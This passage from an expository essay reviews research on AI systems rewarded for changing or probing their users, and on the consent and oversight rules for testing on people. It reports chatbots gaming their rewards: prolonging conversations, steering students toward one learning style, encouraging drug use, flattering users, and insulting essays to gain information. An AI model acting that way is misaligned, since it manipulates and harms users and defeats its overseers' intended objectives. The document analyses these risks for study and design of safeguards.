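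### Shorter horizons

A developer could try to remove the incentive to change users by rewarding the system only for their immediate reactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary user, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one +100. If showing nothing scores zero, a system rewarded for the sum of three ratings gains 100 points by changing Bob. A system rewarded for only the first rating would lose 100 points, so it shows him nothing.

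Krueger and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail, because selection among copies brought the hidden incentive back even though each copy was trained only on immediate reward. A short horizon also doesn't discourage replies that please people immediately. Williams and colleagues' therapy model learned to encourage drug use even when each training conversation contained only one reply. And if only immediate reactions count, the system isn't rewarded for unwelcome advice that the user will later appreciate.

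Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any change a learner caused would benefit a different one. This mostly worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Ignoring the benefits of changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing how a system calculates its reward. They start by marking part of the world, such as users' preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. An ordinary system chooses the action a that maximises

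U(a, Z(a))

where U is the reward and Z(a) is how the user's preferences develop after that action. A system with a path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

where Z(ā) is how they would have developed after some default action ā. The system can still earn reward by serving people well, but it gets no credit for the effects of changing their preferences.

One example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A robot using the method calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Going the long way earns 9 points less than pushing the person would, which is intended, because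 the points don't account for the person's welfare.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15%. Interests still changed somewhat, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. The method removes only the reward for changing people, so it makes a system safe only if the changes that still happen are harmless.

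It also requires an estimate of how each person would have developed after the default action. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation, but Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments with real people cannot generally identify the required effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. A chatbot company would therefore need a trustworthy model of how its users would have changed without the chatbot's influence.

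More recently, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposed limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences away from where a reference system would have left them. This would restrain unintended changes too, but it depends on a similar estimate. A simple limit on the amount of change would also restrict good influence. If it covered beliefs, the conversations with GPT-4 Turbo that weakened belief in conspiracy theories would count against the limit.

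### Which preferences should count

These remedies do not settle what a system should aim for when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage good habits. She could end up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

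Judging everything by a person's original preferences would protect that earlier Alice, but it can also hold people to preferences they would have outgrown. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that systems that hold a whole society to its past preferences will suit it less and less as circumstances change.

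Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including a person's initial preferences and their preferences at each moment. All had flaws. Some rewarded undesirable influence, while others were so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. Mathematics alone may not be able to settle the matter, because the same numbers that describe Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories could describe a change most people would welcome, such as coming to enjoy a healthier life.

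Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of which wishes count. A developer can also forbid a chatbot to lie about a booking without first solving this problem. Alice's case is harder, because an assistant could soothe her worries without telling her anything false, and she would approve of the result.

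## Why a system rewarded for learning may experiment on its users

The incentives described so far reward a chatbot for changing its users, but a chatbot can also gain by learning about them from their reactions. Suppose a writing assistant has no information about whether a user wants blunt criticism or encouragement. It could make the user fonder of the feedback it already gives, or it could find out which kind the user wants and provide that. Finding out is often harmless, but the quickest way to do it may be to send a reply that is worse for the user than the best one available.

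### Trying a reply to see what happens

Computer scientists study this trade-off in bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player chooses among several machines with unknown payout rates. Exploitation means playing the machine that looks best so far, and exploration means playing another to find out whether it is better.

Suppose 60% of users like a chatbot's usual style of answer. A new style would please either 90% of users or 10%, with equal probability. The new style therefore has a 50% chance of pleasing the next user, and a system that maximises only that user's approval will never try it. If a system tries the style once and the user likes the answer, the probability that the style pleases 90% of users rises from 50% to 90%. The following user then has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% chance of liking it. If the first user dislikes the answer, the system returns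 to its usual style.

The trial lowers the first user's chance of a good answer by 10 percentage points and raises each later user's chance by half of 82 − 60, or 11 points. With 1,000 later users, that adds up to 110 extra good answers, against an expected loss of 0.1 good answers for the first user, who gets none of the benefit. The system explores because its score includes later users, even though it gets no reward for learning itself.

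Language models explore poorly by default. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models choosing repeatedly between two options explored too little, both when the options paid out equally often and when one was much better. Making their word choices more random added noise but did not improve the underlying strategy. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports that models explore even less when the options' names hint at which is best, and do very badly if the hint is wrong. Building an explicit exploration algorithm into a model can work much better than relying on a prompt, according to research summarised in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026). These results come from simple games, but they suggest that a chatbot won't experiment skilfully unless someone trains or programs it to.

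### Expected information gain

In active learning, a system chooses a question or action by how much the result is expected to teach. The usual measure is expected information gain, which depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. If θ is what the system is trying to learn, x the reply it is considering and y the user's reaction, then

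EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E[H[p(θ | y, x)]]

The first term is the uncertainty before the reply, and the second is the uncertainty left after it, averaged over the user's possible reactions.

Suppose each user of the writing assistant is equally likely to be thick-skinned or sensitive, so the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the user's type. When a user submits an essay, the assistant has three options. It can correct a typo, and both types react in the same way. It can ask whether the user minds harsh criticism, and 80% of each type answer correctly. Or it can call the essay lazy, and 90% of sensitive users and 10% of thick-skinned users object.

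| Reply | Probability of the likelier type afterwards | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Gain minus a cost of 0.3 for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask directly | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Call the essay lazy | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.231 |

A system that maximises information alone will insult the essay, because the insult separates the two types better than the direct question does. This requires neither hostility nor an incentive to change the user. Subtracting a penalty of 0.3 bits for the insult, or any penalty above 0.253 bits, makes the direct question the better choice.

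The system could also ask more questions instead of using the insult. If the errors were independent, two questions, each 80% reliable, would yield 0.461 bits and three would yield 0.594. But this takes longer, and someone who misjudges their own sensitivity may give the same wrong answer every time.

A reply does not have to be shocking to be informative, and a shocking reply may teach nothing. This is easier to see from an equivalent form of the definition:

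EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E[H[p(y | θ, x)]]

This is how unpredictable the reaction is, minus how unpredictable it would still be if θ were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the game 20 Questions, in which a player asks yes-or-no questions to identify, for example, a famous man. Asking whether he is European might yield 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal yields only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as unpredictable even to someone who knew who he was. Similarly, an insult teaches the assistant little if people's reactions depend mainly on how hungry they are.

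### Language models that choose informative questions

BED-LLM applies this calculation to conversations. The software prompts a language model to list possible answers to the puzzle, discards any that conflict with the replies so far, and proposes several questions. It then uses the model's probabilities to estimate each question's information gain and asks the one with the highest estimate.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o asking the questions, this method identified 86 of 100 celebrities, compared with 45 when the model simply made up its own questions. Most of this gain came from the explicit calculation. When GPT-4o instead used its own judgement to pick the most informative of the proposed questions, it identified only 50. Choudhury and colleagues also tested the method on 200 profiles of people's tastes in films, with five multiple-choice questions for each, and it led to somewhat better recommendations.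 In every test, language models answered the questions in place of people.

A later system, *CA-BED* (2026), plans over several possible turns of the conversation and was also tested on 20 Questions. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) moved the calculation into training by rewarding a small model for questions with a high expected information gain. GPT-5 supplied the probabilities of the answers. The trained model usually won more often than BED-LLM and took 39 seconds per game of 20 Questions, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM.

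For a medical version, Kriz and colleagues trained the model to identify diseases in a guessing game, then had it ask five questions of each simulated patient, played by GPT-5. A second copy of GPT-5 made a diagnosis from the questions and answers. The second copy's accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties, a small but encouraging gain of nine correct diagnoses out of 187.

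Two of their other results suggest how such a system might behave with people. A version rewarded for information over two turns learned to ask for facts that were useless at first but made the next question more informative. A user could find such a question pointless. Another version, trained only on mammals, did badly at identifying other animals because it had never been rewarded for finding out whether an animal was a mammal. A chatbot could similarly get good at detecting the differences between users that its designers had listed but miss others that mattered more. And since the trained model no longer calculates information gain during a conversation, an auditor has no score to inspect to see why it asked something.

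*YIELD* (2026) uses 2,281 recorded dialogues between real people, including oral histories, news interviews and court arguments, and its reward depends on how informative each answer was. But human interviewers asked the questions, so the recordings do not show how anyone would react to questions chosen by the model.

### Rewarding curiosity about the user

The reward can also depend directly on how much a chatbot learns about the person it is talking to. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a chatbot to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two learning styles. After every turn, a separate model estimated the probability of each style. If p(t) is the probability it gave to the student's true style after turn t, the curiosity reward for the next turn was

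p(t + 1) − p(t)

The chatbot also received a reward for the quality of the whole conversation. It learned to ask about the student's preferences in its first message. Another language model judged its teaching better personalised than an ordinarily trained chatbot's in 75% of comparisons, but better overall in only 40%. When the reward was based on the logarithm of the probability, the chatbot won 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on overall quality.

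Small changes to the reward caused bad behaviour. For example, when Wan and colleagues rewarded the chatbot for how accurate its estimate was at every turn, rather than how much the estimate had improved, it learned to prolong conversations. If the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the improvements add up to 0.4 however many turns the conversation lasts, whereas the total reward for accuracy grows with every extra turn.

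Another version of the reward gave the chatbot credit whenever the separate model became surer of the student's learning style, even if the model was wrong. The chatbot then steered conversations to make every student appear to be the same type. It kept proposing hands-on activities to a student who had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it largely to a quality reward that ignored what each student wanted.

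Their remedy was to reward accuracy about the student's true type, which they knew because they had assigned it. Developers of a chatbot that learned from real users would often not know the users' true types. Unless users reliably revealed them, the developers would have to reward some measure of certainty, which is the kind of reward that went wrong.

A later system combines curiosity with an incentive to keep people talking. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) trains a chatbot to explore the traits of a simulated user, and its reward depends on how likely that user is to end the conversation. According to the paper, rewards of this kind can lead a chatbot to ask meaningless, repetitive questions just to prolong the conversation.

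### What deployed chatbots ask

None of these studies documents a deployed chatbot that began probing its users without being trained or told to. The nearest evidence is from *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026), which classified the questions in four public collections of conversations, three with real chatbots and one in which people wrote the assistant's part. Only 17% to 28% of the questions were "curiosity-oriented", meaning they invited the user to explore a subject or examine an assumption. Many of the others asked for details needed for the task or offered to continue.

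Even the curiosity-oriented questions are weak evidence of experimentation. "What assumptions are you making?" may help a user think even if the chatbot never uses the answer. Borah and colleagues also had a category for intrusive requests for personal information, but a chatbot can ask for someone's address because it is imitating a form. To show that a model was experimenting, researchers would need evidence that it chose questions for the information it would get from the answers and changed its later replies in response. The collections mostly cover older models, so they provide little evidence about the systems people use now.

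In a survey by Borah and colleagues, 50 people gave 230 judgements of alternative replies. They usually preferred a direct answer over either kind of question, although the curiosity-oriented questions more often made them want to keep thinking about the subject. Even a harmless question can therefore make a reply worse for someone who only wanted an answer.

### How well models predict changes of belief

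If a chatbot could already predict how each reply would affect a person, it would learn nothing by trying one. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how far current models are from being able to do this. They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In most conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The participants had consented to a study, and the researchers revealed the hidden aims at the end.

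Four language models then read each conversation and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Beliefs moved up or down by nearly 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of the same size. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points and Llama-3.1-70B's was 16.6. By a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the models were wrong by 20 to 22 points.

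Adding people's demographic details and personality scores made little difference. GPT-4o slightly underestimated how much people's beliefs would change, while Llama overestimated it. Existing tools for detecting manipulation were even worse at predicting these changes. Only one of the measures Shen and colleagues tried correlated reliably with the size of the change, and the correlation was only 0.14.

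All these predictions came after the conversation ended, with the complete text available. Choosing a reply is harder because a chatbot would also have to predict what the user would write next.

Models are better at predicting averages. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), GPT-4 simulated Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real average effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, though it overestimated the size of the effects. A company that only wants to know which of two messages works better on average may therefore learn a good deal without showing either to anyone.

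The remaining gap concerns individuals, and a system rewarded for information would have the most to gain from experimenting here. The size of this gap is unclear, however, because some of the models' error comes from people moving a slider carelessly or changing their minds for reasons unrelated to the conversation. A chatbot could not learn to predict that part, whatever replies it tried.

### When a probe changes the person

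The calculation of information gain assumes that testing a user does not change the user's type, but it may. Suppose that calling an essay lazy makes half of the thick-skinned users sensitive to later criticism. Among users who do not object to the insult, 90% were thick-skinned when they read it, but only 45% still are. Harsh criticism would then be the wrong choice for most of them, even though the test was accurate when the chatbot ran it.

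Psychologists have long studied a milder version of this problem, the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour can change it. In one study described in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, students who answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations.

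Better trials have found much smaller effects. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with over 100,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. There were signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. In the six trials with plans registered in advance, the effect was −0.02 (uncertainty interval −0.07 to 0.04). It was also close to zero (0.02) when an interviewer asked the questions, which is the situation most like a conversation, though those trials were small.

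A single polite question therefore probably changes most people's behaviour very little, but questions can also affect how people feel. According to *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, people who completed questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who did not. Trials of polite questionnaires also don't show how people would react to an insult, or to a question that a chatbot asked every day.

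If a probe can change the person, a system rewarded for learning about its users can also gain reward by changing them. A reply that made every user sensitive would make the writing assistant certain of its users' type, although it would have learned nothing about how they differed before. Developers can avoid rewarding this by measuring what the system has learned about how the user was before the reply. If they measure only how predictable the user is afterwards, the system gets full credit for making everyone alike.

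### Learning without probing users

A company can get much of the same information in several ways without letting a chatbot choose replies for what they reveal. The first is to use the chance variation in ordinary replies, which places no extra burden on users. This works well for learning what suits users in general. It is less helpful for learning about one particular user in one conversation, and it gives no information about replies the chatbot never sends, though little is lost when those replies are insults.

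Companies can also pay volunteers to take part in experiments. Shen and colleagues tested harmful hidden aims on people who had consented and who learned the truth afterwards, and avoided subjects where bad advice could be dangerous. Volunteers may react differently from ordinary users, but a chatbot that has learned from them which questions are informative will need to experiment less on anyone else.

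Simulated people are cheaper still. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had language models answer a survey on their behalf. The models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Simulations do worse at predicting how effects differ between people or circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A chatbot that adapts to individuals depends on these differences, so simulations can't fully replace people.

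Finally, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward, as in the writing example. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes an assistant for web tasks that weighs the value of each question against the burden of answering it and the risk of disclosing private information. The number of questions per interaction is also limited. The assistant accounts for how often it will reuse an answer, because a preference may be worth asking about if it applies to twenty tasks but not if it applies to only one.

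It makes sense to reuse the answer to a question about someone's preferred airline seat, but reuse weakens a fixed penalty for harm. In the writing example, a penalty of 0.3 bits prevented the insult when the assistant used the lesson only once. If it can use the lesson twice and the value of the information doubles, the insult scores 2 × 0.531 − 0.3 = 0.76 and the direct question 2 × 0.278 = 0.56, so the assistant goes back to insulting the essay, even though the harm to the user hasn't changed. If the lesson also applies to other users, as in the bandit example, almost any fixed penalty will eventually be too small. A rule that forbids insulting people to see how they react does not have this weakness, although someone still has to decide which replies it covers.

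## Consent, review and control groups

University researchers usually need a committee's approval to study how people react to insults about their essays. A company can usually change what its chatbot writes to millions of people without such approval, because of how the rules define research and whose research they cover.

### What the rules count as research

In the United States the main rules are called the Common Rule, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Someone becomes a human subject if an investigator doing research obtains information about them through an intervention or interaction, or uses private information that identifies them. An interaction is any communication or personal contact between investigator and subject. An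 intervention can be a physical procedure, such as taking blood, or a change the investigator makes to the person's surroundings for research purposes.

Every chatbot reply is an intervention in the statistical sense, because it sets what the user reads. The legal definition also requires a research purpose, so the same words can meet that definition when a university sends them for a study, but not when a company sends them as part of its ordinary service.

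A company's A/B test looks more like research, because the Common Rule's definition of research includes testing and evaluation. Arguably, though, finding out whether version 8 of a product beats version 7 produces no generalizable knowledge. Most companies don't have to settle this question, because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't cover a company that tests its own chatbot with its own money, even if the company hopes to produce generalizable knowledge.

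The definition echoes HHS's *The Belmont Report* (1979), a statement of principles by a US national commission. The commission distinguished research from practice, which it defined as interventions designed solely to help a particular patient or client and reasonably likely to succeed. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) calls this a segregation model. The commission accepted that the two can happen together, and held that an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

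Commercial chatbots don't fit well into either of the Belmont Report's categories, practice and research. A reply to someone in distress may help, but the company also wants that person to come back, and nobody designed the reply to test a hypothesis. The Belmont Report explicitly declines to make policy on social experimentation and leaves the problem to a successor body. Its advice on new treatments seems more useful here: a radically new procedure is not research merely because it is untried, but it should be formally studied early on to establish whether it is safe and effective.

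### What a review board would ask

Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review. The board has to find that a study's design keeps risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the study has extra safeguards for people who are easily pressured. Researchers normally also need the subjects' informed consent.

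The rules leave some room for deception. A study that uses brief, harmless "benign behavioral interventions" on consenting adults can be exempt from most requirements if it also protects their privacy. If the study misleads participants about its purpose, they must have agreed beforehand to being misled. In other research, the Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if this is necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards.

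Two features of these rules are poorly suited to chatbots. "Minimal risk" means a risk no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. As flattering chatbots become part of daily life, a study that exposes people to flattery may come to count as minimal risk, even if the flattery does harm. The Common Rule also directs boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board would not count the risk that a persuasion study helps someone build a more persuasive chatbot.

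### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute over a company's test began in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. One experiment hid some of the posts by friends that contained positive words, and the other hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Both experiments had a control group whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random.

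When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, which were about equally small. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. Hiding positive posts also made people write about 3% less, which probably matters more than the change in word choice to a company that depends on what its users post.

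Kramer and colleagues did not measure mood directly, and an average this small could hide a larger effect on a few depressed users. The controversy was mainly about consent. The researchers argued that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, and that this counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that the project did not fall under its programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

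Five weeks later, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish and accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

This criticism is fair, because consent under the Belmont Report requires people to know the procedures, purposes and risks, and to be able to withdraw. Accepting general terms when opening an account provides hardly any of that. Facebook could have invited users to join a study and revealed the details later, since telling them in advance which posts would disappear might have spoiled the experiment.

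### The case for testing on users

People might not have complained if Facebook had simply decided to show everyone fewer positive posts. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, suspected that people object more to a test than to an untested policy. In their first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that the director put up posters in every treatment room, and a third group that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

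The pattern held for most of the other topics tested, from genetic testing to retirement plans, but not for basic income. The 16 studies had 5,873 participants in total. Health professionals disliked the experiments about as much as the other participants did.

The reasons people gave were inconsistent. In four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had told the people affected or asked for their consent. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although no one had asked for consent there either. Meyer and colleagues argue that imposing an untested policy often amounts to running one arm of an experiment without the other.

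Their argument applies fairly strongly to chatbots. Suppose that in any month 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users make a seriously bad decision after consulting it, and that a new version would raise this to 1.1%. Releasing it to everyone would harm an extra 100,000 people a month, and the company may not notice, because the rate could also change with the season or the news. A randomised test with 163,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and would harm about 163 extra people. This assumes the company can find out what every participant decided, which is the hardest part of such a test.

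Intuition is a poor substitute for testing. When the education company Pearson tested encouraging messages in its teaching software, students who received none attempted more problems than those who did. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer objects to leaving such decisions to the intuitions of whoever happens to become chief executive. Governments can also be tempted to skip testing. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to roll out programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them.

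### Do people really dislike experiments?

The behavioural scientists Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation for why people object to experiments on the blog Data Colada. If 30% of people can't eat one dessert and a different 30% can't eat another, then 60% will object to an experiment that gives each person one or the other, even if none of them dislikes experiments. On this view, researchers should compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the option they like least.

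Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, ran this stricter test by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In every scenario except the one about self-driving cars, four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. Opinion was more divided than the averages suggest, with 44% of people ranking the experiment worst and 37% best.

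Later attempts to extend the finding had mixed results. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) describes one direct replication and six looser ones, with 5,200 people in total, and concludes that there is too little evidence of a general dislike of experiments. The direct replication did reproduce the effect, as Aarhus University acknowledges in *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out that the looser replications changed the wording, the tense, the number of hospitals and the questions all at once. Nobody can tell which change made the effect disappear, and some of the measures still showed it.

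The effect therefore seems real in the original scenarios, but it depends on details that nobody has identified. None of these studies covered chatbots. They also concern what people object to, and people could have good reasons to dislike a particular experiment.

### Why a control group isn't enough

Meyer and colleagues' argument is strongest when both options are acceptable and whoever chooses between them wants what the subjects want. A hospital director comparing two ways to prevent infections meets both conditions, but a company comparing two degrees of flattery may not meet either. The fact that people haven't consented to an untested policy also doesn't justify testing it without their consent. One could equally conclude that both require consent, and Meyer and colleagues agree that insisting on consent before an untested policy is introduced is often perfectly reasonable.

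Choosing the right outcome to measure matters as much as having a control group. A controlled test that measures the wrong outcome can make a company more confident in a bad decision. For example, OpenAI ran A/B tests before releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and the users in them seemed to like the new version.

Testing can make matters worse, because a company that runs hundreds of tests and keeps whatever brings people back may select for dependence on its chatbot. So besides whether a company tests its changes, it matters who chooses the outcomes and whether anyone can stop a release that scores well on the company's own measure.

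### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act restricts certain effects on people, whether or not anyone is doing research. Its Article 5(1)(a), in the wording that began to apply in February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
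- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion clause, Article 5(1)(b), bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where this materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which do not bind the courts, confirm that all the conditions must be met and distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They also say that nobody has to intend the manipulation. A system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training, for instance by exploiting human feedback. Williams and colleagues observed something close to this in their simulations.

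Most ordinary replies would not meet the first condition, because correct information and open argument are not manipulative techniques. A flattering reply that makes someone less willing to apologise might meet it, but the harm would hardly be significant. The arguments about universal basic income were hidden, but they barely changed opinions and caused no obvious harm. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in users who seemed dependent on it would be a much stronger candidate for prohibition. Even then, being gullible or lonely is not obviously one of the vulnerabilities that Article 5(1)(b) lists.

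The third condition is a claim about a treatment effect, and a single transcript can rarely show whether it is true. A regulator could make a plausible case from the system's design and the pattern of complaints, but a randomised comparison would be better evidence, and usually only the company can run one. Article 5 itself does not require the company to run the comparison, or to ask users first if it does.

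### What each safeguard can detect

Several practical measures would make a company's interventions more controlled. They detect different problems, so one cannot simply replace another.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out group that keeps the old version for months | Slow effects of a change | Harm that both versions do |
| Outcomes that measure welfare | Replies that users like but that serve them badly | Harm that users never notice, and rare harm in small surveys |
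| Panel of consenting users | Effects of hidden or riskier replies | Effects on people who would never volunteer |
| Published test plan | Outcomes that the company picked or dropped after seeing the results | A poor choice of outcome, unless someone objects |
| Outside audit | Tests and results that the company did not disclose | Effects that nobody measured |

The main reason to keep a control group is that some effects take longer to appear than a typical test lasts. Meta's tests of its AI characters usually lasted seven days, while Eugene Torres's delusions developed over weeks. A company could keep a random 1% of users on the old version for six months and compare them with everyone else. It would have to end the comparison early if the new version fixed a dangerous fault, because withholding the fix would be wrong.

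To measure welfare, a company could ask people a month later whether they followed the advice and whether they regret it. Such surveys cover fewer people than the logs, so they can miss small effects. In the example where bad decisions rise from 1% to 1.1%, a survey of 2,000 people per group would have only about a 6% chance of detecting the rise. Users are also poor judges of harm to others. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering replies more highly even as they became less willing to make amends, so a survey about a quarrel should ideally include the other person.

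Tests that would be hard to justify on unsuspecting users can be run on panels of people who have consented. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that A/B tests on social media don't obtain their subjects' consent. For sensitive topics or possibly deceptive tests, it suggests using a website the researchers control, where they can obtain consent or explain the study afterwards. People can also enrol without learning a study's exact aim, as they did in the eight-week trial of hidden political arguments. Registering a study's design does not replace consent. The Zurich researchers had registered theirs but had not asked their subjects.

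A plan is still useful against selective reporting. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes and its new version affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Naming the main outcome beforehand prevents the company from presenting a chance result as its main finding. The plan should also state how small an effect the test could detect, since a test that is too small can make a harmful version look safe. *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025) argues for such calculations after replications of a web-design test found much smaller effects than the original. It also reports that large companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year. Publishing a plan for each would make the important ones hard to find, so it would make more sense to start with tests of a chatbot's tone, memory and handling of advice.

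To check a claim about cause and effect, an auditor would need the random assignments, the hidden instructions, the version histories and the outcomes for people who left, besides the published results. Outsiders seldom have this additional information. It would also be sensible to bar reviewers with conflicting interests, as the Common Rule does, and to give reviewers the authority to halt a test. Neither Cornell's review board nor the journal's editor had that authority over Facebook.

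Disclosure can also deter open testing. Meyer and colleagues warn that policymakers who expect objections may abandon randomised tests or run them in secret, and a company that saw the reaction to Facebook's paper could do either. A confidential audit would reduce the incentive to do so, but users would then have to trust the auditor's judgement without seeing the evidence.
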